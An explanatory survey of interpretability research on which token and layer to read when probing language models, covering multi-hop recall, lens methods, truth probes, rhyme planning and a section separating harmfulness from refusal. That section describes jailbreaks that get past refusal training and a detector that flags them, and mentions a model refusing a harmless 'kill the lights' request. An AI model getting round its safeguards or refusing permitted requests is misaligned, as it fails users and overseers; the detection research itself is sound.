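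Reading only early layers is no safer. In the first ten layers of LLaMA 2 7B, a reader at "is" would usually find neither Lennon nor Ono. Even at "Imagine", reading only the first 20 layers of LLaMA 3 70B would often mean stopping too early.

The reading method also matters. In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity in early-layer states at "Imagine", but the entity appeared among the logit lens's top words only in later layers.

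The right token to read also depends on word order. *Hopping Too Late* uses prompts in which the relation comes before the song. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a model in which the bridge entity appears at the token for the first relation, with strong evidence by layer 5. The second step begins at the token for the second relation. In both cases, the bridge entity is readable at the token that completes its description.

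### Scoring the first token of a name

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and read the state at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'". They chose this position because work on single facts had pointed to the last subject token. They applied a logit lens at each layer and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder".

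For the first step, they tested whether this score was higher for the original prompt than for one with a different song, such as "Thriller", or a different relation, such as "a plagiarist of". By chance, it would be higher half the time. At the best layer of LLaMA 2 7B, the original prompt scored higher in 71% of the song comparisons and 63% of the relation comparisons. In the 70B model, it did so in 78% and 76%. Changing the relation is the stricter test, because a model that merely associates "Superstition" with Stevie Wonder would pass the song test.

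For the second step, they nudged the state in the direction that raises the score most steeply. They then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases at the best layer of the 7B model and 61% in the 70B model, where chance would again give 50%. Both steps succeeded together in at most 46% of cases in the 7B model, compared with 25% by chance.

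These averages combine very different results for different kinds of question. When the prompt asked for the president of a country described by its national anthem, the change-of-entity test succeeded in 92 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Yang and colleagues say their results may be a lower bound, since they tested one layer at a time and other pathways may exist. A comparison with *Hopping Too Late* supports this. In Yang and colleagues' test of LLaMA 2 7B, the score for the change of song peaked at the last layer, where the lens simply gives the probability that the name comes next in the text. A model that identified the singer only there would have no layers left to look up his mother. But *Hopping Too Late* found the bridge entity in the same model, at the corresponding place in the sentence, from about layer 9, so the logit lens probably detected the first step long after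 it happened.

### Back-patching

A model can complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly but still get "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" wrong. In such cases, Biran and colleagues still found the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) at the end of the description "the performer of Imagine" 41 to 78% of the time. They suspected that the model identifies the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could have supplied the second fact.

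Back-patching tests this idea in three steps:

1. The model reads the question, and the researcher records the state at one token in a later layer.
2. The model reads the same question again, and the researcher puts the recorded state at the same token in an earlier layer.
3. The model computes the remaining layers as usual and gives an answer.

The state thus passes through some layers a second time, already containing the results of the first pass. Nothing from outside the model enters the computation, so a correct answer has to come from information already stored in the model.

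For each failed question, Biran and colleagues checked whether back-patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer. Depending on the model, it corrected 32 to 66% of the failures when done at "Imagine" and 36 to 62% when done at "is". At "is", it worked best when the state came from an upper layer and went into a low one.

These are best-case figures. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers to try, and choosing the successful one requires knowing the answer. Some successes may be luck, and Biran and colleagues say that the method isn't practical for answering questions. The evidence on timing is mixed. In four of the six models, the bridge entity became readable between 0.2 and 3 layers later in failed cases than in correct ones, but in the other two it became readable slightly earlier.

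Still, the results are a reason not to infer missing knowledge from a wrong answer. In 33 to 65% of the failed cases, Patchscopes even found the correct answer at "is". Patchscopes may have helped produce that answer, though, because it inserts a late state into an early layer while the model runs another prompt. This gives the model extra layers to process the state, much as back-patching does.

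### Answers without a bridge entity

A reader may also find no bridge entity because the model never represented one. A model trained on many texts that mention "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" together could output her name without identifying Lennon. Biran and colleagues tried to exclude such shortcuts by removing every question that a model could still answer with one part missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". This removed 10 to 14% of the questions. The filter cannot detect cases where a model has learned the whole phrase together with its answer.

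The order of the steps is less clear in longer chains of facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. On two-step questions, the bridge entity became readable at the subject before the answer did at the last token, as in the earlier work. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject only from layer 5.6. At the last token, that bridge entity became readable only around layer 19.

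Patchscopes output from such early layers is noisy and can match an entity by accident, but the order in Llama 3 8B stayed the same after Liu and colleagues removed suspicious matches. In GPT-J's unfiltered averages, the first bridge entity still came before the answer.

Liu and colleagues propose that the wording near the end of a question can bring up a likely answer directly, in parallel with the step-by-step route. To test whether models rely on this early answer, they replaced single states with those from a run where noise had corrupted the subject. In GPT-J, this did more damage at the last few tokens in early layers than at the subject. In Llama 3 8B it did much less, so the model with the clearer inversion seems to depend less on the early answer. So an answer becoming readable first is weak evidence that the model skipped the intermediate steps.

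The intermediate step may be missing in some models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, with a question in seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three said that someone was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last asked for a birth year. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, and other wordings didn't help. The prompt contained the facts, so the models didn't have to recall them. A reader that found no trace of the intermediate person in such a model could well be correct, although failure at the task doesn't by itself show which step went wrong.

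### Bridge entities that take several tokens to name

A logit lens ranks single vocabulary tokens, but many names and concepts span several tokens. The score Yang and colleagues used depends on the first token of "Stevie Wonder", which "Stevie Nicks" shares.

A newer lens has the same limit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, it uses a matrix J that contains the average effect of a small change in a state on the final-layer states at the same and later tokens, measured over 1,000 texts. The readout for a state h is

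lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh)),

where W is the matrix in the model's output step that scores each vocabulary token. Leaving out J gives the logit lens. The correction makes earlier layers more readable, although roughly the first third remain noisy, and Anthropic reports that the intermediate steps of a maths problem appear in the right order. But every direction that the lens uses still belongs to a single token.

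*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) illustrates the problem with a prompt for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the intermediate concept is "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but "black" could equally be part of "black coffee". Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't identify the concept either, because "hole black" would have the same average.

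Their method, Concept Lens, first has the model complete each highly ranked token into a concept. It then puts each candidate concept into a fixed text that ends with an unrelated sentence about Paris, and derives one direction for the whole concept from the model's states on that sentence. Finally, it ranks these directions together with the vocabulary tokens by how well they match the original state.

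To test it, Gong and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,200 pairs of incomplete sentences. Each sentence describes a concept without naming it and asks for something related to it. All the concepts take two to four tokens in each of the five models tested, which range from 8 to 70 billion parameters. The method succeeded on a sentence if it ranked the concept among the top ten at any layer in a middle range chosen in advance.

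Concept Lens succeeded on 36.6% of sentences on average with the J-lens and on 54.5% with the R-lens, a variant that works better in early layers. A lens with a fixed list of 38,400 concepts succeeded on 21.7%, and the list contained only 25.7% of the concepts in the benchmark.

Many of the misses occurred because the candidate list lacked the right concept, so Concept Lens couldn't return it even if the state matched it well. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the list, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8% of sentences, depending on the model and lens.

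The concept can also be partly guessed from the text alone. In Qwen3.6-27B, asking the model to suggest concepts without clues from its activations produced the right one more often than starting from R-lens tokens (61.7% against 43.0%). Two further tests show that the ranking still depends on the state and that the derived directions affect the answer. When Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed but used the state from the other sentence in the pair, the share of targets in the top ten fell from 68.9% to 3.6% in the same model. When they removed the direction for one concept from the activations and added the direction for its partner, the partner's answer entered the model's top ten in 27.6% to 60.9% of trials, compared with at most 4.8% for random directions.

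Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a model need not represent the intermediate concept on every sentence, and suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form it when prompts end with "Please provide only the answer:". With the J-lens, the success rate for Qwen3-14B was between 0.3 and 4.2% on a subset reworded this way, compared with 31.5% on the full benchmark. With the same rewording, the rate for Gemma-3-12B was 43 to 56%. Their measure takes the best layer but doesn't search across tokens, so it could have missed the concept at an earlier token, such as the end of the concept's description.

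## Judging truth and harm: signals concentrated at a few tokens

Whether a statement is true or a request is harmful depends on the whole text rather than any single word. For example, "The city of Riga is in" is neither true nor false until a country follows. Researchers looking for these properties therefore can't choose which token to read by locating a name like "Imagine", and most have read the last token.

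### Why researchers read the last token

In a left-to-right transformer, only the last token's state can depend on the entire text. Reading only that state also gives one vector per text, which is convenient for a linear probe. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a blog report on Llama-2-13b-chat, takes all its activations from the last token because, in most of its 18 datasets, the truth of the text can't be determined before that token. For example, some texts end in "true" or "false" or in the letter of an answer.

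Five of the datasets add the phrase "The probability of the answer being plausible is" after the answer. This phrase makes an assessment of the answer useful at the last token, where the model has to predict the next word.

Reading the last token works less well when the text continues past the point that settles its truth. If an answer begins "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and then describes the city, "Hartford" settles whether the answer is correct, and the model need not carry that judgement forward to the last token. The blog report could not have detected such a loss, because it scored each probe against the best probe for the same dataset, which also read the last token.

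### Finding the answer within a response

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of token matters for detecting a model's errors. Four models, versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, gave free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. A linear probe then predicted from a single state whether each answer was correct.

They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the response is correct, regardless of what comes after them. In the Connecticut example, these are the tokens of "Hartford". To find them, they showed a language model a few examples and had it extract the exact answer from each response.

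They trained probes at every layer and at every token from the end of the question to the end of the response. In Mistral-7b-instruct, the signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the response went on, then peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again towards the end but stayed below that peak. Probes at middle to later layers often worked best. The pattern was the same in nearly all the datasets and models.

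The table gives results for three datasets, covering trivia, common-sense reasoning and maths. The measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. For each token, Orgad and colleagues used the layer that worked best on separate validation data.

| Model and dataset | End of question | Last token of response | Last exact answer token |
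|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3-8b-instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3-8b-instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Reading the exact answer token instead of the last one raised the AUC by between 0.02 and 0.18. The last token always carried some signal, so an investigator who read only that token wouldn't have concluded that the model represents nothing about its errors. But they could have wrongly concluded that the activations reveal no more about errors than the output does. On trivia questions in Mistral, the last-token probe reached 0.71, while a simple measure of how strongly the model's output favoured the exact answer tokens reached 0.75. The probe at the exact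 answer token reached 0.85.

These experiments are two years old and used small models. A follow-up, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), probes the final token, the token before the exact answer and the last token of the exact answer while blocking attention between tokens. Its results suggest that a few tokens in the question are also critical, because they convey what the question is about.

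### Training a probe on every token

Orgad and colleagues' method has to locate the answer before it can read the signal. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) instead train a probe on all the tokens of a statement. They object that a last-token probe depends on the model moving the signal to the last token.

Their method, sAwMIL, uses multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a group of items and not to each item. Here the group is a statement and the items are the states at its tokens. To build a probe for true statements, the method assumes that at least one token in a true statement signals truth and that no token in any other statement does. Training has three stages:

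1. The method fits a linear classifier that gives every token a score. Each token in a statement that is not true should score −1 or lower. In a true statement with n tokens, one token should score +1 and the others may score −1, so the average should be at least (2 − n)/n. For ten tokens that is −0.8. This condition leaves open which token scores high.
2. The method labels the highest-scoring tokens from the true statements as positive, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens get a negative label.
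3. It trains an ordinary linear classifier on the individual tokens with these new labels.

In the second stage, the researchers mark the part of the statement that completes the claim and restrict the method to it. In short statements, this part has only a few tokens. The method learns which of them carry the signal.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one such probe for true statements, one for false statements and one for statements that are neither, then combine the three. Their example of "neither" is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Both names are invented, so the model can't have learned anything about them. The combined probe can also abstain when its scores don't clearly favour one class.

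They tested it on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. The three datasets contain roughly 22,700 statements about city locations, drug uses and word meanings, and about half of the statements are negated. The signal was often strongest in the third quarter of a model's layers.

For comparison, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a linear classifier with the same three classes on last-token states only. sAwMIL did better in 46 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, which they see as support for their claim that truth signals often appear before the final token. The evidence is indirect because at test time both classifiers scored every token and used the highest score. The last-token classifier had to score kinds of tokens it had not been trained on, so it could have done worse even if the last token held the full signal.

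One of their examples shows more directly why reading at the last token is risky. They applied a common type of probe to Llama-3-8B, based on the difference between the average last-token states of true and false statements. When a false statement appeared inside a longer text that ended in a question, the probe scored 0.39 at the statement's full stop (correctly "false") but 0.95 at the final question mark ("true"). sAwMIL's probes responded only at the tokens that completed the claim.

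### Truth or something correlated with it

True statements tend to be more likely as text than false ones, and models tend to be more confident in their correct answers. So a probe applied at the token where it best predicts correctness may be tracking likelihood or confidence instead of truth. Picking the best of many tokens can also inflate the probe's score by chance.

Orgad and colleagues tested their probes on datasets the probes had not been trained on. The probes usually did better than chance, but rarely better than a measure taken from the model's output alone. They transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia questions and questions about film roles. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several task-specific signals and no single representation of truth, and that earlier work may have overstated how well truth probes generalise.

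In another test, they sampled 30 answers to each question and picked the one their probe rated most likely to be correct. A probe that detected only a question's difficulty wouldn't help, because all 30 answers are to the same question. The probe's choices improved accuracy on all three datasets tested, in some groups of questions by 30 to 40 percentage points. One of these groups consists of questions that the model answered the same wrong way at least half the time. Choosing the most frequent answer fails on this group almost by definition, so the gain is measured from a low starting accuracy. But it shows that the probe isn't just picking the most frequent answer.

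Their data also suggest that confidence plays a part. Probes trained to recognise different patterns of error easily identified questions to which the model gives many different answers (AUC 0.84 to 0.90), but were much worse at identifying questions to which it keeps giving the same wrong answer (0.59 to 0.67). One would expect this if the activations reflect the model's confidence more clearly than its correctness.

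*How well do truth probes generalise?* used TruthfulQA, a set of questions with plausible but false answers, to separate truth from likelihood. Of the probes that transferred well between datasets, 94.6% measured more than how likely the text was. A comment on the post points to two datasets of negated statements, such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", where true statements tend to be less likely as text than false ones (correlations of −0.63 and −0.89 in LLaMA-2-70B). Truth probes often still work on these datasets.

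sAwMIL's third class, "neither", is another safeguard. In Llama-3-8B, the probe based on average last-token states separated true from false statements about cities well, but it also confidently labelled most statements about invented cities as true or false. Separating true statements from false ones is therefore not enough to show that a probe reads truth. However, sAwMIL's "neither" statements all contain invented names, so a probe could learn to detect unfamiliar words instead.

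Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether their directions influence what the model writes. They gave the model the beginning of a true statement, shifted the state at its last token along a direction, and measured the probability of the correct ending. A statement counted as a success if opposite shifts had opposite effects and the effect had the same sign as in most other statements. By this rule, a shift towards "true" can count as a success even if it makes the true ending less likely. Passing the test shows that the direction affects the output, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents truth.

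### Harmfulness and refusal at neighbouring tokens

Models usually refuse harmful requests, so refusal is the obvious correlate of harmfulness. Chat models receive each request inside a template that adds a few fixed marker tokens after the user's text. Earlier studies had read the last of these tokens, just before the reply begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared that token with the last token of the user's instruction. The request is complete at both positions.

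They first observed that the template tokens help produce refusals. When they left these tokens out, the share of harmful instructions that Llama 3 8B refused fell from 96% to 59%. In Llama 2 7B it fell from 100% to 85%, and in Qwen2 7B from 98% to 81%.

They then computed two average states at each token and layer, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. To find out what separates these groups, they looked at cases where the model had behaved wrongly and calculated

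s = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless),

where h is the state and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive s places the case with the refused harmful instructions. The table shows where the misbehaving cases fell on average.

| Instruction | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepts it | with refused harmful instructions | with accepted harmless instructions |
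| Harmless, but the model refuses it | with accepted harmless instructions | with refused harmful instructions |

The states group mainly by harmfulness at the last instruction token and mainly by refusal at the last template token. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

For some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training, reading only the last template token can produce a false absence. When the model complies, its state at that token resembles that of a harmless request, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that the model did not recognise the harm. A trained language-model reader that receives only this state could lead to the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that uses the last instruction token, and it flagged all the successful jailbreaks on Llama 2 and Llama 3 that placed the request in a specially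 constructed text.

The detector's other results are less clear. It flagged only 53.5% of these jailbreaks in Qwen2, and 41.6% of successful jailbreaks in Llama 2 that used persuasive wording. Among harmful requests that the models accepted without a jailbreak, it flagged 93.9% in Llama 2, 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. In many of the missed cases, the model may have represented the request as harmless. But the detector's threshold is the point where a state is equally similar to both averages, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge may not be the best choice.

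When a model refuses a harmless question about how to "kill the lights", its state at the last instruction token resembles its state for a harmless request that it accepts. An investigator who read only that token could make a different mistake and conclude that the model will not refuse.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the signal at the instruction token is just an early sign of refusal. They derived a harmfulness direction from the states at the last instruction token and a refusal direction from those at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. At the best layers, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions made Llama 3 refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. A refusal alone therefore doesn't show which direction produced it.

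To separate harmfulness from refusal, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. "No" is the right answer for a harmless request, but a refusal might also begin that way. When they added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests in Qwen2, the answers began to change to "Certainly". With the refusal direction, they mostly stayed at "No". The other models gave similar results. If the harmfulness direction only triggered refusals, it should have kept the answers at "No", and if it only made the model agree, it shouldn't have made Llama 3 refuse ordinary requests. This is stronger evidence than the clustering, which shows only a correlation.

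Later work supports the separation and extends it to other layers and tokens. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families and finds that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions differ most in late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model where harm becomes readable in the middle layers. The change that accompanies refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer, and its size grows from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. A probe that finds harm in the middle layers could easily miss the refusal, even at the same token.

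The separation between harmfulness and refusal may not be complete. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) trained a harmfulness classifier on the states of diffusion models at the positions of the future response. The classifier mostly gave low scores to harmless requests that the model refused and high scores to harmful requests that it accepted, which suggests that it does not only detect a coming refusal. But a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, so the paper does not claim that the classifier detects harmfulness alone.

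In models that write out their reasoning before answering, the two signals can be much further apart. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) sampled positions throughout the reasoning and could read harmfulness at all of them, though less clearly in the middle. The MLPs' contribution to refusal was weak at the quarter, half and three-quarter points, then jumped at the first token of the answer. Someone checking the MLP outputs for refusal halfway through the reasoning would find little, even if the model later refuses.

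## Planning a rhyme or a chess move in advance

The readers described so far were used to look for information about text the model had already read, such as the performer of a song or the harm in a request. A plan concerns text the model has yet to write. In a rhyming couplet, the end of the first line restricts the last word of the second, which makes that word easier to predict well before the model writes it. If the model chooses the word, or only its sound, before it begins the second line, some state at or before the line break should encode the choice.

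### Candidate rhymes at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They inspected its activations with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for the model's MLPs that breaks their computation into *features*. Each feature is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and only a few are active at any time. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

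According to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), suppressing the "rabbit" feature at the newline made the model end the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too. In "His hunger was a powerful habit", the model replaced "like a starving", which suits a rabbit but not a habit. The features at the newline therefore influenced the earlier words in the line as well as the rhyme. Adding a feature for "green" could make the line end in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme.

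Maar and colleagues find these examples persuasive but few, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the model is closed. They also point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the last word of the first line. Lindsey and colleagues' study shows that this model represents candidate rhymes at the newline, but not whether it also represents them at the token just before.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) derive two conditions for planning from this work. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept at a later position. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the planned one. They require causal evidence for both, because successful probing doesn't establish planning. If a model only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and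 so on, a probe could predict many of its later tokens, although continuing the series takes no planning.

### Reading the rhyme before the line begins

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the token at which open models hold the coming rhyme. They took 1,200 couplets written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets and tested them on the other 200. Each probe used the model's state at one token and one layer to predict the rhyming word the model would write. The probed tokens were the last word of the first line (the *rhyme word*), the newline after it, and the tokens of the second line.

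Some text is easy to predict several tokens ahead, so probes were first tested on ordinary text as a control. They got steadily worse the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than a guess from word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average, yet the probe at the newline did far better than the eight-token probe on ordinary text.

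In the largest model of each family, probes at the rhyme word and the newline clearly outperformed those at the tokens of the second line, even though the later tokens are closer to the upcoming rhyme and can attend to everything that the newline can. Someone who probed only the current token, a few words into the second line, could conclude that the model had not yet settled on a rhyme, when the same kind of probe at the newline just before that line would have found it.

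To compare models of different sizes, Ma and Rui subtracted the accuracy at the first token of the second line from the accuracy at the newline, using the layer with the largest difference. In Gemma 3, this gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was not distinguishable from zero in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but it was clear in the largest model of each family. The confidence intervals do not account for choosing the layer with the largest gap.

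The model may not use the information a probe finds at the newline. If the activation there contains a copy of the sound of the rhyme word "fright", a probe can narrow the coming rhyme down to words like "night" and "light", even if the model never uses the copy at later tokens. Ma and Rui raise this possibility and test it with activation patching.

### Moving the patch from one token to the next

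They built five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear" or "doom" and "dread". They replaced the model's state at one token and layer with the state from the other prompt in the pair, and counted how often the second line rhymed with that other prompt's word. They drew 100 samples for each combination of token and layer, 20 per pair. As controls, they replaced the state at the rhyme word with a vector of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence, and the second line almost never rhymed with the other prompt's word.

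In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, the token that mattered depended on the layer. Patching the rhyme word was very effective in early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work at the same depth, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs, with rates from 40 to 90% for individual pairs and a 95% confidence interval of 48 to 78%.

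This crossover makes sense if attention heads copy the rhyme from the rhyme word to the newline around layer 30, and the model then reads it from the newline when writing the second line. Patching the rhyme word would then change the rhyme at the newline only if the patch is applied at a layer before the copying. Ma and Rui trace most of the copying to five attention heads, while patching MLP outputs at the newline had no effect. In Gemma's tokenisation, a comma sits between the rhyme word and the newline, and patching the comma did almost nothing at any layer.

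Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B gave a different result. Patching the rhyme word stayed effective well beyond the middle layers, while patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer. A patch at one layer can fail because later layers bring the original information back, so Ma and Rui also replaced a token's states at all layers together:

| Model | All layers at the rhyme word | All layers at the newline |
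|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The eleven smaller models gave between 0 and 7% at the newline. Probes at the newline still predicted the coming rhyme well in both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In these two models, the newline holds information about the rhyme, but the models apparently do not get the rhyme from that position when they generate the second line.

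The next table shows what a researcher might conclude from one reading or patch alone.

| Experiment | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the newline | the model holds its rhyme here | the model holds its rhyme here |
| Patch at the newline, early layers | the newline plays no part | the newline plays no part |
| Patch at the newline, just past the middle layers | the rhyme depends on the newline | the newline plays no part |
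| Patch at the rhyme word, early layers | the rhyme depends on this word | the rhyme depends on this word |
| Patch at the rhyme word, just past the middle layers | this word hardly matters | the rhyme depends on this word |
| Patch at the opening words of the second line | these words carry no rhyme | these words carry no rhyme |

A researcher who patched only the newline in Qwen3-32B could conclude that nothing in the model's activations determines the rhyme before the second line begins. That would be a false absence, since the second line depends heavily on the token just before the newline. Patching only the rhyme word in Gemma-3-27B, and only above layer 30, would lead to the same mistake. For Qwen3-32B, the probe at the newline misleads in the opposite way, because it suggests that the model relies on a state it barely uses.

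### Steering instead of patching

Maar and colleagues reached a similar picture with a different intervention and more models. They worked with ten groups of rhyming words and 85 training lines for each group. For each pair of groups, they computed a steering vector

s = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme),

where the states come from one layer and one token at the end of the first line. They then added s to that token's state on new lines that end in the old rhyme, and checked whether the model's second line ended in the new one. They did this in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

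Steering at the rhyme word worked in all the models tested, usually in the lower layers. In most models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the correct one. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Size alone therefore does not explain which models use the newline, since Gemma2 9B does and the larger Qwen3-32B does not.

When Ma and Rui repeated their own experiment using steering vectors instead of patching, the three largest models behaved as they had before. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of cases between layers 30 and 40.

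In another test, on Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the rhyme word, the newline, or both. The model did badly with both blocked. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well, although it prepared best with neither blocked. A study that blocked only one of these tokens could have wrongly concluded that the model makes little use of it.

This result also limits what the crossover at layer 30 shows. A late patch at the rhyme word leaves the original rhyme intact at the newline, so it has little effect even if the model could have used the rhyme word instead when writing the second line. The blocking experiment suggests that either token can largely make up for the loss of the other.

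### Whether looking back counts as planning

Most of these models rely on the rhyme word alone, which may not be planning. A model needs a representation of "fright" to process the text, and that representation may well include how the word sounds. When the model reaches the last word of the second line, an attention head could attend to "fright" and retrieve "night" without the model selecting it in advance. Steering the rhyme word in a low layer would still change the rhyme, because it has much the same effect as giving the model a different word to read.

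Ma and Rui describe such models as conditioning on the rhyme word, and say that a new planning site emerges only at the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues count the steering effect at the rhyme word as evidence of forward planning. The dispute is partly about definitions, but backward planning offers a test. If a model represents a rhyme in advance and uses it, the earlier words of the second line should also depend on that rhyme.

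In one example from Maar and colleagues, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure this effect over many couplets, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what remained. For example, the model might complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" even without seeing a first line that ends in "brick". In every model, the completions had the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

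Hanna and Ameisen came to a more negative conclusion about five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders to trace how features influence one another. In the larger models, information about the rhyme usually reached the second line late. Features that indicate an approaching line end directed attention back to the end of the first line, and features for the rhyme's sound then became active in the second line. Reading the activations at the second line's opening words would reveal no rhyme because the model had not yet moved that information there.

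To test for forward planning, researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models then used the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is a substantial effect because they ordinarily rhymed only about 60% of the time.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took lines written with and without steering towards a new rhyme and removed the last word of each. The model then completed both kinds of line while being steered towards that rhyme. If the earlier words in the steered lines had prepared for the rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when completing those lines. It did so about equally often for both kinds, with a slight difference in the expected direction in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

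Hanna and Ameisen's test could easily miss slight preparation for a rhyme, because they kept the first line and the steering in place, which strongly pushed the model toward the new rhyme whatever words came before it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test can detect preparation that begins only a word or two before the rhyme, as when "in the" leads to "night".

Hanna and Ameisen found a few such short-range features in Qwen3-14B. For example, a feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". Both results are therefore compatible with models that prepare the end of a line but not the whole line. Ma and Rui's patching experiments cannot show how early preparation begins, because their example prompts already include the first three words of the second line.

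A task with a much shorter range gives clearer evidence. Hanna and Ameisen had the models continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. In Qwen3-14B, features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the model wrote "an". Switching such features off in cases that a model had answered correctly made it produce the correct "an" less often, and multiplying them by five in cases that it had got wrong improved performance drastically.

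For nouns that take "a", both interventions had almost no effect. The models default to "a", so they can get these cases right without using information about the noun. Researchers who tested only such nouns would have concluded that the features play no part in choosing the article.

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect when they steered at the question mark of questions whose answers were nouns like "eye" or "heart". In all 23 models, steering towards a different noun also shifted the choice of article. Relying on an earlier token can therefore be part of planning, but the evidence for planning comes from the words between that token and the planned word. For rhymes, this evidence is weaker than for articles and depends on the test.

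A model may also represent a sound in advance rather than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the end of a line between the rhyming words "night" and "light", in both directions. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, less than steering between rhymes could achieve. In the Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found separate features for a rhyme's vowel and its final consonant. Testing for the word "night" in the model's state at the end of the first line could find nothing, even if that state specifies which sounds the next line will end in.

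### Chess moves at their target squares

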